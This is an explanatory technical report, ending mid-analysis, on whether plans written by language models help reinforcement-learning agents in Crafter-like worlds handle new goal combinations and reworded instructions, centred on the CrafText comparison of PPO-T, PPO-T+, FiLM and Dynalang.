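# Do plans written by language models help reinforcement-learning agents reach new goals, and what happens when the goals are reworded?

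## What does it mean to give a reinforcement-learning agent a plan?

Instruction following is the problem of building an artificial agent, such as a kitchen robot or a video-game character, that achieves a goal a person has stated in ordinary language. One common way to build such an agent is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and adjusts itself to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In recent years, researchers have often added a large language model that turns the person's sentence into a plan, a list of steps for the agent to work from. Whether the plan helps seems to depend on whether the goal itself is new or only its wording.

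### A stone pickaxe

Suppose an agent receives the instruction "craft a stone pickaxe" in Crafter, a world resembling Minecraft that Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. The world is a flat map of 64 by 64 cells with forests, lakes, caves and monsters, and the game generates a new map for each episode (one run from start to finish). The player has 17 actions, including moving in four directions, interacting with whatever is in front, placing a table and making a stone pickaxe. The player can choose to make the pickaxe from the start, but the action has no effect without the required materials.

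The materials form a chain. According to the list of requirements in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), a stone pickaxe takes wood, stone and a nearby table. Stone takes a wood pickaxe, which takes wood and a nearby table, and the table takes wood as well. So the player has to:

1. collect wood
2. place a table
3. make a wood pickaxe
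4. collect stone
5. make a stone pickaxe, next to a table

with enough wood left over for the last step. Each line hides a stretch of walking, turning and staying alive.

In this report, the *goal* is the state of the world that counts as success. *CODE-SHARP* (2026), which writes tasks of this kind as small programs, expresses the goal here as a single inequality: the pickaxe level in the inventory is at least 2. The *instruction* is the sentence that tells the agent what to achieve, and many instructions can express the same goal. The numbered list above is a *plan*, and each line is a *subtask*.

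### Learning from a reward that rarely comes

Training changes one part of the agent, the *policy*. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a map from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. In Crafter, for example, the policy can be a neural network that outputs a probability for each of 17 actions at every step, and the agent draws its next action from these probabilities.

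The network sees only the part of the map on the screen, which reaches four cells to either side of the player and three cells up and down. That is 63 of the map's 4,096 cells, or about 1.5%. Because of this *partial observability*, the same picture can call for different actions depending on, for example, whether the agent passed a rock face a minute ago. Many agents therefore carry a memory. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt and enlarged Crafter and made it run more than a hundred times faster. They tested one agent with a recurrent unit, a small network that passes a summary of the past from each step to the next.

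Rewards are also rare. Crafter gives 1 point the first time in an episode that the player unlocks each of 22 achievements, with small adjustments for health lost and regained. When the agent must follow an instruction, the main reward comes only once, at the end. In CrafText, a benchmark of written tasks set in the Craftax world (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025), the agent gets 1 point for completing the instruction, plus the game's own achievement rewards at a fiftieth of their size to encourage it along the way. A reward that comes rarely is called a *sparse reward*. It doesn't show which of several hundred earlier actions deserve the credit, and an agent that has never happened to make a stone pickaxe has no success to learn from.

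Formally, training looks for the policy that maximises the expected sum

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t,g),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $g$ the goal, $R$ the reward and $\gamma$ a discount slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the CrafText setting, a point earned 300 steps from now is worth about 0.05 today. The goal appears in the formula but not in the agent's input. The agent gets a sentence and has to infer the goal from it.

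The main experiments search for this policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The current policy first plays for a while. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates an *advantage* $\hat{A}$: how much better things turned out than a second network had predicted at that moment. Several rounds of adjustment on the same batch of experience then make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The danger is overdoing it, because one lucky batch can wreck a policy that worked. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $r$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

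$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Suppose the policy chose "collect stone" with probability 0.10 and it paid off. Raising that probability to 0.12 improves the score, and raising it further brings nothing more from this batch. The limit matters a good deal. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all. The CrafText agents trained in 1,024 copies of the world at once, 100 steps at a time, up to a billion steps, which makes a little under 10,000 rounds of playing and adjusting.

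PPO fits the policy only to inputs that came up in training. The policy's behavior on any other input, including a sentence it has never received, is a by-product of that fitting.

### How a sentence gets into the network

A policy takes numbers, so a text encoder first has to convert the sentence into a list of them, always of the same length. This list is the *embedding*. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes the ideal: texts with similar meanings land close together and texts with different meanings land far apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

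$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The basic CrafText agent joins the embedding of the instruction to the numbers that describe the picture, and the policy works from both.

Real encoders fall short of the ideal, and the one in CrafText is not especially strong. It is DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's 2018 language model BERT. Volovikova and colleagues keep it frozen, so training the agent doesn't change it. BERT produces a vector for each piece of a text but none for the whole sentence, as *Sentence-BERT* (2019) points out, so people either average the vectors or use the one for a special marker at the start. CrafText uses the marker's vector. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) cites evidence that averaging consistently works better, and adds that on one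 standard test of sentence similarity, even the averages do worse than a much simpler method that averages fixed word vectors. Those tests compared sentences and didn't involve a game agent, so they make problems in CrafText likely but don't prove them.

Two sentences with the same meaning can get different embeddings because the encoder computes embeddings from the words, and different words produce different embeddings unless training has brought them closer. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, which doesn't require "craft a stone pickaxe" and "forge a sturdy pickaxe from stone" to have the same embedding. Even the embedding of an identical phrase changes with the sentence around it. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) placed phrases in different sentences and found an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between BERT's embeddings of the same phrase.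 Models built specifically for embedding have a similar, perhaps milder, problem. When *PTEB* (2025) paraphrased the texts in 20 test datasets, average scores fell on 18 of them, which suggests that some of the original performance depended on shared words. Paraphrases of short sentences relied heavily on swapping synonyms, and most instructions to game agents are short sentences.

If training includes several wordings of each goal, the policy can learn to respond to all of them in the same way despite their different embeddings, and probably to some other wordings with nearby embeddings. But the distance between two embeddings can be a poor guide to whether the goals call for the same behaviour. "Craft a stone pickaxe" and "craft a wood pickaxe" differ by one word but call for different behaviour, while the "forge" sentence calls for the same behaviour as the first but shares almost nothing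 with it except the nouns "stone" and "pickaxe". The policy has to learn, from only a sparse reward, to react to the small difference and ignore the larger one.

### Two ways to wire the agent

A planner offers a way around this. The *planner* is the language model that turns an instruction into a plan, and the policy then receives the plan in place of the instruction. Side by side, with $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $I$ for the instruction and $p$ for the plan:

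| | Instruction-conditioned agent | Plan-conditioned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the policy | $(o_t, I)$ | $(o_t, p)$ |
| Where the text comes from | a person | the planner: $p \sim P(p \mid I)$ |
| Choice of action | $a_t \sim \pi(a \mid o_t, I)$ | $a_t \sim \pi(a \mid o_t, p)$ |
| Text in the example | "forge a sturdy pickaxe from stone" | "collect wood, place table, make wood pickaxe, …" |

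*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperIgor, a method that trains the planner and agent together. SuperIgor uses a variant of the setup in the right-hand column in which the policy receives only the current step of the plan.

For a given instruction and observation, the chance that the plan-conditioned agent takes action $a$ is

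$$\sum_{p} P(p \mid I)\;\pi(a \mid o_t, p).$$

The first factor covers understanding the instruction and doesn't depend on the game state. The second covers carrying out the steps and no longer depends on the instruction. This split lets a language model trained on a large amount of text interpret the instruction, while a policy trained for a billion steps in the game carries out the steps.

The idea is older than large language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) describes systems that parsed an instruction into a formal language before acting on it, and notes that a sequence of instructions can speed up learning by giving the policy a structure. A clear modern example is IGOR, from Volovikova, Skrynnik and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following with Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in Virtual Environments*. Its language model turns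 "Vanquish a pair of undead and gather water" into Defeat Zombie, Defeat Zombie, Collect Water. An intermediate module replaces each subtask with a fixed numerical code and gives the codes to the policy one at a time, so the policy never receives free text. The policy earns a reward of 1 for each subtask completed, which makes the reward far less sparse.

With this split, the policy sees only the plan, so it cannot recover anything the planner leaves out of the original instruction. If the plan omits the wood pickaxe, an agent that follows it exactly will reach a rock it cannot mine. Some instructions are also hard to express as a list of steps. For example, the second half of the CrafText instruction "Craft a wooden pickaxe but avoid making a stone pickaxe" prohibits an action instead of adding a step.

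### New goals and new words

An agent that only repeats its training tasks is of limited use, and a task can be new in two different ways.

A *new-combination test* gives the agent a new goal made of familiar parts. Volovikova and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to place a stone block beside a lake and to build a square out of plants, and now has to build a square out of stone. In the pickaxe world, an agent might practise "craft a stone pickaxe" and "drink water" separately and then get both in one instruction.

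In a *rewording test*, the goal and the behaviour it requires are the same as in training, and only the sentence is new. For example, one CrafText goal is to put a stone one block to the left of a furnace. The training sentences use names such as "kiln" and "heating station" for the furnace, and the test includes "Put a stone block just left of the smelter."

Every test of new combinations is also partly a test of wording, because a new goal needs a new sentence. But a test of wording can reword a goal the agent already knows, so it doesn't have to involve a new combination.

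A plan should help an agent with new combinations of goals. Crafter's 22 achievements make 231 pairs. If the planner can break an unfamiliar pair into familiar subtasks, the policy needs to master only the 22 behaviours and how to switch between them, without practising every pair. The language model also supplies knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to discover by accident, such as the need to make a pickaxe before mining.

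The case for rewording looks, if anything, tighter. Let $s(p)$ be the agent's success rate on a goal when it works from plan $p$. Its success rate on instruction $I$ is then the average of $s(p)$ over the plans that the planner writes for $I$. For two instructions $I$ and $I'$ that express the same goal, the success rates can differ by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{p}\big|P(p \mid I)-P(p \mid I')\big|,$$

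which measures how far apart the two sets of plans are. If "craft a stone pickaxe" and "forge a sturdy pickaxe from stone" lead to the same plan, the bound is zero and the change of wording cannot touch the agent. Seeing that the two sentences mean the same thing is an easy exercise for a modern language model, much easier than finding iron in a cave. The whole argument rests on the "if", though: the planner has to write the same plan for both, and recognising that two sentences agree does not guarantee that.

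Volovikova and colleagues ran the first large comparison of the two set-ups on CrafText, and the results matched half of these expectations. Plans helped the agents with new combinations but not with familiar goals in new words. That is odd, because the new combinations also came in unfamiliar sentences.

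## How does a language model's plan reach the policy?

The odd result on CrafText is easier to understand once we know how a plan reaches the policy. A planner can provide a whole plan or one step at a time, and it can write steps freely or select them from a list. The system also needs a way to determine when a step is finished, and the planner may or may not receive a new observation of the world afterwards. Researchers have made these choices differently, and each one changes what the policy has to learn.

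### Five steps of five words

Volovikova and colleagues used CrafText to compare PPO-T, an agent conditioned on instructions, with PPO-T+, an agent conditioned on plans. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 writes the plans, and PPO-T+'s policy receives each one as a single embedding.

The prompt for GPT-4 starts with a short description of the game, covering its trees, stones, coal, iron, crafting tables, furnaces and terrain. It then lists the kinds of action the agent can take, which are moving, collecting, crafting, and using or placing objects. Next, it gives the instruction and requests a numbered list of at most five steps, each of at most five words, using only object names that exist in Craftax. The prompt ends by telling GPT-4 to check itself and to "replace any incorrect terms in the instruction with their correct Craftax equivalents."

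That last rule is meant to protect the policy from unfamiliar wording. If the instruction mentions a kiln or a smelter, the plan should say "furnace", so the policy never needs to learn the other words. But the prompt doesn't give a complete list of names, and it barely restricts the verbs. Its examples include "chop trees", "mine stones" and "gather coal", which all describe collecting something. "Collect wood" and "Chop trees for wood" both follow every rule in the prompt.

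The length limits also restrict how much detail a plan can include. A plan can have at most 25 words, fewer than some of the instructions it replaces. One CrafText goal is to place a furnace four blocks above a stone, and "Place furnace four blocks above stone" is one word over the limit for a step. A plan for the stone pickaxe fits into exactly five steps, but the main comparison used CrafText's Medium tasks, which can take up to nine. For the longer tasks, GPT-4 has to merge steps or leave some out, and the policy has to learn the rest without the plan's help. The instruction is also the only part of GPT-4's prompt that changes, so the plan cannot depend on whether the nearest coal is two cells away or across a lake.

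Both agents use the same network. It combines the embedding from the frozen DistilBERT encoder with the output of a convolutional network that processes the image, then passes both through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which serves as the memory. PPO-T+ gets the same embedding from its first action to its last, so the policy has to work out how far the agent has come from the image and its memory, not from the text.

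The reward is the same too, so PPO-T+ gets no reward for completing a step of its plan. Each agent also trains with the same procedure for 48 hours on the same type of graphics processor, so any systematic difference in results has to come from the text. The comparison can't separate two possible causes, because the plan both adds steps that the instruction doesn't mention and replaces unusual words with standard ones.

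### The whole plan or the current step

With $e$ for the text encoder and $\phi(t)$ for the number of the step in force at time $t$, the two ways of feeding a plan $p=(p_1,\dots,p_n)$ to the policy are

$$a_t \sim \pi\big(a \mid o_t,\, e(p)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_t \sim \pi\big(a \mid o_t,\, e(p_{\phi(t)})\big).$$

PPO-T+ works in the way on the left, IGOR and SuperIgor in the way on the right.

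The difference matters a lot for new combinations of goals. If every step of a plan is one of Crafter's 22 achievements, a stepwise policy only ever receives 22 different texts, even when the combination is new. A policy that receives the whole plan could get any of about 5.2 million five-step lists. Most of these make no sense, but a new combination will still usually produce a list, and therefore an embedding, that didn't occur in training. So the argument that the policy needs to master only 22 behaviours holds in full for stepwise agents, while PPO-T+ depends on the new plan's embedding being close to one for which it has learned useful behaviour.

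Stepwise input also has a weakness, because the policy cannot look ahead. An agent that sees only "collect wood" cannot tell how many later steps will need wood, and it may move on with too little. Planners can address this by repeating a subtask or adding a number, and IGOR's training data contain subtasks such as "Collect Iron with count 1". A policy that sees the whole plan can, in principle, learn to collect enough the first time. It can also go back if it has missed something, whereas a stepwise agent that moves on too early no longer sees the step it failed to finish.

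### Free text or a fixed list

Early work showed that plans a language model writes freely can look correct to people but be impossible to execute. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked models to plan household tasks such as making breakfast, with one worked example in the prompt and no further training. The plans were for VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 basic actions. Ten human annotators judged whether each plan would complete its task. They accepted 78% of the plans from GPT-3, the largest model in the study, and 70% of plans written by people, who had to use a restrictive graphical interface. But the simulator could execute only about 8% of GPT-3's plans.

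Most of the failures had simple causes. "I first walk to the bedroom" isn't in the required form, "walk to" plus a place. "Microwave the chocolate milk" contains words outside the simulator's vocabulary, and "open TV" fails because a television has to be switched on. Some plans also skipped a necessary action, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. People correct these small errors without noticing, which is presumably why the annotators were so lenient.

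To fix this, Huang and colleagues listed all 47,522 steps that the simulator allows, computed an embedding for each, and replaced every step from GPT-3 with the allowed step whose embedding was closest by cosine similarity. They then put the replacement back into the prompt so that GPT-3 continued from an allowed step. They also chose a worked example that resembled the task. With all three changes, the share of executable plans rose to 73%, compared with 36% without the matching.

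The share that annotators judged correct fell from 78% to 66%. GPT-3's drop alone could be chance, since the standard errors were 6 and 8 points, but Codex, a related model, also fell, by 10 points. Some losses came from steps that had no single matching entry in the list, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste". The quality of the match also depends on the embeddings. When Huang and colleagues averaged fixed word vectors instead of using a sentence encoder, executability for GPT-3 dropped to 47%.

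VirtualHome doesn't run a step it cannot parse, so the failure is visible. But a trained policy that receives free text produces an action from the embedding of any step, however strange the phrasing. If "Chop trees for wood" never came up in training, there will be no error, but the agent may play worse.

IGOR closes this gap by allowing only known subtasks. Volovikova and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, a small language model, to turn differently worded instructions into lists of these subtasks, using example pairs made for the game. They trained the policy separately on the subtasks.

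One of the two worlds used to test IGOR was IGLU, where an agent builds structures from coloured blocks according to a written dialogue. The data are scarce, with 109 instructions for training and 41 for testing. The F1 score is 1 when the agent builds exactly the target figure, and missing or extra blocks lower it. IGOR scored 0.46 when its agent walked and 0.52 when it could fly. BrainAgent, which had won the 2022 IGLU competition with a walking agent, scored 0.36. BrainAgent is instruction-conditioned, meaning that its policy works from an embedding of the text, along with some hand-made features.

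IGOR's score depended partly on the vocabulary used for subtasks. A row of five red blocks can be five subtasks, one for each set of coordinates, or a single subtask that describes a box of a given size, position and colour. Volovikova and colleagues compared Flan-T5's plans directly with the target figures and measured 0.34 with single blocks and 0.42 with boxes. With boxes and extra training examples in other colours, the plans scored 0.50. The finished agent scored about the same, which suggests that the policy built roughly what the plans described and that most of the error came from the plans.

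The other world was a modified Crafter with written instructions. IGOR completed all the subtasks in 60% of test episodes, against 36.4% for Dynalang, an agent that receives the instruction directly and learns by predicting future images and text. Another language model, Mistral-7B, had varied the instructions by replacing words with synonyms and rewriting sentences in the style of Tolkien, so that "gather a nugget of mithril" stood for collecting iron. The result is only weak evidence that plans help when goals are reworded, because IGOR and Dynalang differ in their whole method of learning, IGOR's policy had a curriculum that gave it more practice on subtasks it hadn't mastered, and the overall test score doesn't separate new wording from new combinations.

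IGOR's planner also does less than GPT-4 does for PPO-T+. In the Crafter data, "forge an iron weapon" becomes the single subtask Make Iron Sword, without the wood, table, furnace and pickaxes that come before it. The policy learned those earlier steps through practice. The planner's job is therefore closer to translation, which is probably easier to do consistently than planning every step.

A closed subtask vocabulary requires someone to know the subtasks in advance, which Volovikova and colleagues name as IGOR's main limitation. A list of Crafter's achievements, for example, has no entry for placing a table two steps to the left of a lake. CrafText has many such goals, so a suitable list would need entries for objects, directions and distances, and the policy would need training on them.

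### Who decides that a subtask is finished?

An agent that receives its plan one step at a time needs some signal to move from "collect wood" to "place table". PPO-T+ doesn't need this signal because its policy always has the whole plan.

In IGOR, a program called the Task Manager checks whether each subtask is complete and gives the agent a reward when it is. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar checker, which compares the game state before and after each action. For example, when a table appears, the checker marks Place Table as achieved and gives the agent an extra reward.

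Rewarding each subtask makes *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions deserve the reward, much easier. Suppose a stone pickaxe takes 300 actions, 60 for each of five subtasks. With the CrafText discount, a reward for the first subtask is worth about 0.55 at the start, compared with 0.05 for a single reward at the end. An agent that completes three subtasks and then dies also learns from the attempt, whereas an agent with only the final reward gets no reward for it.

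Rewarding the agent for each subtask requires someone to write a test for every subtask. This is easy if the subtask is an achievement that the game already records, but hard if the planner writes free text. CrafText has tests for its goals, written by a person who knows the game, but none for the steps in the five-step plans GPT-4 writes. The agent is also rewarded for completing a pointless subtask if the planner includes one.

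Robots rarely have a game engine that can confirm a subtask is finished, so researchers often train a separate checker. The robot benchmark *RMBench* (2026) uses a small network that estimates at each moment whether the subtask is over. A single positive reading isn't reliable enough, so the robot moves on only after eight. These don't have to be consecutive, so scattered false positives could add up to eight during a long subtask.

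*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studied systems in which a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to movements, carries out a planner's steps. It compared returning control to the planner at fixed intervals, after a duration the planner estimated, and when a detector reported success. The detector performed consistently well, even with a moderate error rate. This suggests that a learned detector is practical where nobody can write exact rules, although it needs training examples of finished and unfinished subtasks.

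The remaining option is to let the policy decide when to move to the next step. SuperIgor adds a DONE action that brings up the next step of the plan. No one has to write or train a checker, and the planner can use subtasks that the game doesn't record. But the agent is rewarded only after completing the whole instruction, and Volovikova and colleagues say this makes learning harder in two ways.

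One problem is exploration. An untrained policy that picks at random among 17 game actions and DONE will choose DONE about once every 18 moves, so it reaches the end of a five-step plan in roughly 90 moves, usually without having finished any of the steps. The other problem is credit assignment. If the agent does succeed, the reward doesn't show whether it chose DONE at the right moments, or whether its behaviour during "collect wood" was related to collecting wood. A policy could even learn to ignore the steps and still earn the reward on familiar goals. SuperIgor addresses these problems with a curriculum that starts with one-step plans.

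Agents built entirely from language models face the same choice. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026), the model that carries out a subtask also reports, with each action, whether the subtask is complete. *HiPER* (2026) has the agent decide whether to switch, then name a subgoal, then act, and it splits the learning signal among these decisions. Training can then penalize a bad switch without discouraging a good action.

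### Planning once or planning again

Making a plan only at the start takes little compute. CrafText has about 3,900 instructions, so writing one plan for each is a small job compared with a billion steps of training. The policy also works from the same text throughout the episode. But conditions can change during the episode, and a plan to collect iron may no longer be the best one to follow once night falls or a zombie appears.

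An agent can do worse when it replans at every step than when it replans less often. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B a text description of Crafter and had it both plan and act, with no extra training. They varied how often it made a new plan and ran 100 episodes for each setting. Planning about every four steps worked best. Never planning did worse, and so did planning before every action, even though it used the most computation.

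Their explanation starts from the value of a new plan. If $V(c_t,p)$ is the reward the agent can expect from situation $c_t$ under plan $p$, replanning is worthwhile when the average gain,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(c_t,p_{\text{new}})-V(c_t,p_{\text{old}})\big],$$

exceeds its cost. The cost includes computing time and also instability. A planner that isn't quite reliable may send the agent towards stone, then towards water, then back to stone. In a second environment, where the agent searched a graph of which it could see only a part, the agent that always planned backtracked the most. Paglieri and colleagues didn't measure the instability cost directly, but the backtracking fits their account.

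Frequent replanning would add another risk for an agent like PPO-T+. Each new plan is sampled from the planner's distribution $P(p\mid I)$, so the wording could change in the middle of an episode even if the intended step didn't. Llama can probably treat "mine stone" and "collect stone" as the same instruction, but a small policy behind a frozen encoder may not.

Paglieri and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, first to imitate recorded games and then by reinforcement learning. Agents that could choose when to plan learned faster than agents without plans, but both levelled off at similar performance. When people wrote the plans, the agent trained only by imitation often ignored them, for example by fighting nearby monsters when the plan was to mine stone. After reinforcement learning it followed them reliably, and with human plans one agent mined a diamond, which no agent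 managed alone. The policy therefore has to learn to follow plans, in addition to being given good ones.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, kept goals up to date with fewer calls to the language model. The model writes a program that takes a description of the current situation and returns three goals with priorities. The program runs at every step without calling the model, which revises the priorities only once every two million steps, based on what the agent has achieved so far.

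In a preliminary version, the goals reached the policy only as text, and they made no visible difference for the first two million steps. Qi and colleagues therefore added a mask that blocks actions unrelated to the current goals. The mask is loose at first, tightens until 40% of the way through training, and then loosens until it disappears at 80%. After 10 million steps on a fast version of Crafter, the full method scored 43.9 on the game's overall measure of achievements, compared with 40.0 without the mask and 38.5 with a mask that never loosened.

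After 5 million steps, the full program-based method scored 33.8 points and plain PPO scored 24.8. Two methods that queried a language model every 200 steps scored about 28.5. They ran at 30 and 90 game steps per second, compared with 1,850 for the program-based method and 13,530 for plain PPO. In the same time, plain PPO could therefore have played about seven times as many steps as the program-based method, which the comparison at equal steps doesn't account for. The agents in this experiment had no instructions to follow, only the game's achievements.

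*Plan-and-Execute* (Li, Zhang and Cui, 2026) introduces PLEX, whose planner repeatedly breaks an instruction into subtasks as the agent goes along. PPO-T+ connects text and picture by joining two lists of numbers, whereas PLEX uses *cross-attention*: it cuts the picture into patches, compares the text embedding with each patch, and gives more weight to the patches that match.

PLEX's gains were largest on long tasks. In MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks, the hardest test required the agent to carry out several steps in order, including activating a wand and killing a monster. PLEX scored 0.62, PPO 0.0 and NovelD, a method that rewards the agent for exploring unfamiliar situations, 0.1. On the easiest task, all three scored about 0.9. PLEX also learned faster than the baselines on a hard task in MiniGrid, a simpler grid world. Li and colleagues changed both the planner and the way the agent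 combines text with images, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. They also expect sentence embeddings to reduce the effect of differences in phrasing, but they didn't test rewording.

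## Do plans help with combinations of goals not seen in training?

Many of the comparisons so far changed the planner, the policy and the reward at once, so it is hard to isolate the plan's effect. The CrafText experiment makes this easier because its two agents differ only in the text they receive. PPO-T receives the instruction, and PPO-T+ receives GPT-4's plan. The experiment then tests both agents on goals they did not see in training.

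### Goals, wordings and checkers

Volovikova and colleagues built the CrafText tasks in three layers. The top layer has 12 *scenarios*, which are types of task with blanks to fill in, such as building a square from some material. Filling in the blanks produces a goal, such as building a stone square with two blocks on each side. Each goal comes with five or six instructions. CrafText has 476 goals, 203 of which are only for testing.

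Nearly all the goals belong to one of four categories:

- *Achievements* (164 goals) are things the game already records, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond. An instruction can combine several of them or rule one out.
- *Building* (95 goals) means making a line, square or cross out of a given material.
- *Localization* (91 goals) means putting an object at a given distance and direction from another, as in "Place the table two steps to the left of the lake."
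- *Conditional* tasks (111 goals) make one action depend on another, as in "Craft a sword after gathering two stones."

The remaining 15 goals mix categories and are among the hardest. The main experiment uses the Medium set, which covers all four categories but leaves out the mixed goals and the longest tasks.

Each scenario has a checker, a function that tests whether the goal currently holds. For "Place a 2x2 wooden square", CrafText runs the square checker with wood as the material and 2 as the side length. The checker runs after every action, and the episode ends when the goal is complete, the agent dies or time runs out. The success rate is objective because nobody has to judge whether the agent succeeded. But the checker tests only the goal, so the agent can take many unrelated actions along the way and still succeed.

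GPT-4 wrote the instructions. It was prompted to write an example and five paraphrases for each goal, with different synonyms for the objects, a different order of mention, and language ranging from simple to complex. The resulting vocabulary is about 3,000 words. Some of the instructions are strange, such as "Arrange the tables in a square pattern using 9 stone blocks", which mixes up two materials. Volovikova and colleagues say the benchmark's main limitation is its lack of instructions written by people. This could also favour PPO-T+ a little, because GPT-4 writes the plans too, and its own phrasing may be easier for it to interpret than a person's.

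In the new-combination test, an agent that has practised putting a stone one block to the left of a furnace may have to put a furnace four blocks above a stone. The agent can use a stone that is already on the map, or place a stone first and then the furnace. GPT-4 has to choose one of these approaches without seeing the map. The goal may also be reworded, for example as "Set the forge four spots to the north of the boulder".

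### Four agents

Besides PPO-T and PPO-T+, Volovikova and colleagues trained two agents that receive the instruction without a plan. One is called FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation. PPO-T processes the image first and joins the text to the result. In FiLM, the text changes how the network processes the image. A convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the picture. FiLM computes a scale $\gamma_c$ and a shift $\beta_c$ from the instruction $I$ for each map $F_c$ and replaces it with

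$$\gamma_c(I)\,F_c+\beta_c(I).$$

The network can learn to amplify the maps that respond to stone and suppress the ones that respond to trees when the instruction mentions stone. This happens at every layer of the image network, so the instruction can affect what the agent picks out of the scene from the first layer onward.

The other is Dynalang, which makes predictions with a learned model of the world. IGOR outscored it in the modified Crafter. Dynalang has 281 million parameters, many more than the PPO agents.

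All four agents trained for 48 hours on one Tesla V100 graphics processor. Dynalang gets less experience in that time because it also has to train its world model, and Volovikova and colleagues suggest that it may have needed longer. The PPO agents were less likely to need more time. Matthews and colleagues found that plain PPO, with no instructions to follow, earns about 90% of the maximum reward in their fast copy of Crafter after 51 minutes on a single processor. PPO can therefore learn the game itself well, so much of the difficulty in CrafText must come from the instructions and from goals that the original game doesn't have.

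For the evaluation, each agent attempted every instruction in 50 different worlds. The table gives the success rate on training goals and then on new combinations.

| Agent | Conditional | Building | Localization | Achievements | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T (instruction) | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.25 → 0.13 | 0.33 → 0.17 | 0.55 → 0.34 | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| PPO-T+ (plan) | 0.17 → 0.20 | 0.24 → 0.17 | 0.30 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.43 | 0.45 → 0.28 |
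| FiLM (instruction) | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.38 → 0.20 | 0.29 → 0.19 | 0.76 → 0.38 | 0.43 → 0.26 |
| Dynalang (instruction) | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.12 → 0.09 | 0.15 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.10 |

PPO-T+ has the highest total on new combinations and beats PPO-T in all four categories. Volovikova and colleagues conclude that PPO-T+ is better at breaking new instructions into subtasks it can reuse.

But all the scores are low, and some of the reasons are unrelated to language. Volovikova and colleagues broke down one unnamed agent's results by the objects in each task. Its success rate was 90% for tasks involving trees, 45% for stone, 40% for tables and furnaces, 3% for water, 2% for iron, 1% for coal and zero for plants. The agent could place two tables in a row 78% of the time but three in a row only 20% of the time. It completed the smallest stone square in 9% of episodes and one with three blocks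 per side in 0.4%.

A plan can't help much when the policy lacks the skills its steps require. If the policy has never learned to find coal, the step "mine coal" is no more useful to it than the original instruction. The argument that plans help with new combinations depends on the agent having mastered the parts, and in CrafText it often hasn't. Even the standard example of the test, building a square out of stone after practising with plants, mostly measures whether the agent can build squares at all.

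### Better learning or better generalisation?

The plan gives PPO-T+ a lead over PPO-T of 0.05 on the training goals and 0.06 on new combinations. PPO-T+ may simply have learned more in its 48 hours and applied that extra skill to the new combinations. If so, only about 0.01 of its lead there comes from better generalisation.

That calculation assumes a lead should carry over at full size, which is questionable when every agent loses so much on the new goals. PPO-T kept 55% of its training score. If PPO-T+ had kept the same share, it would have scored

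$$0.45\times\frac{0.22}{0.40}\approx 0.25.$$

It scored 0.28. By this measure, about half of the lead comes from better learning and half from better generalisation. I see no strong reason to prefer either measure in general, so the totals alone aren't enough to tell how much of the lead comes from each.

In the achievements category, PPO-T+'s lead over PPO-T shrinks from 0.15 in training to 0.09 on new combinations, and both agents keep just over 60% of their training scores. This is surprising because the case for plans looks simplest here, where a new goal is just a new list of familiar subtasks. If plans made recombination easier, PPO-T+ should have kept a larger share of its training score than PPO-T.

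The other three categories show the opposite pattern. In training, PPO-T+ is 0.02 ahead on conditional tasks, 0.01 behind on building and 0.03 behind on localization. On new combinations, it is ahead by 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 respectively. In these categories, the plan made almost no difference on familiar goals but helped somewhat on new ones, as we would expect if plans improve generalisation.

The sizes of these leads are plausible too. A conditional instruction can mention actions out of order, and a plan lists them in the order the agent has to do them. Placing a furnace to the left of a stone mainly requires getting one placement right, so splitting it into steps adds little.

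But the smaller scores are hard to trust. FiLM scored 0.07 on the conditional goals it trained on and 0.17 on new ones, so either the test goals are easier than the training goals or the scores are noisy. This 0.10 gap is larger than any of the plan's leads on new combinations. Easier test goals wouldn't affect a comparison of two agents on the same test, but noise would.

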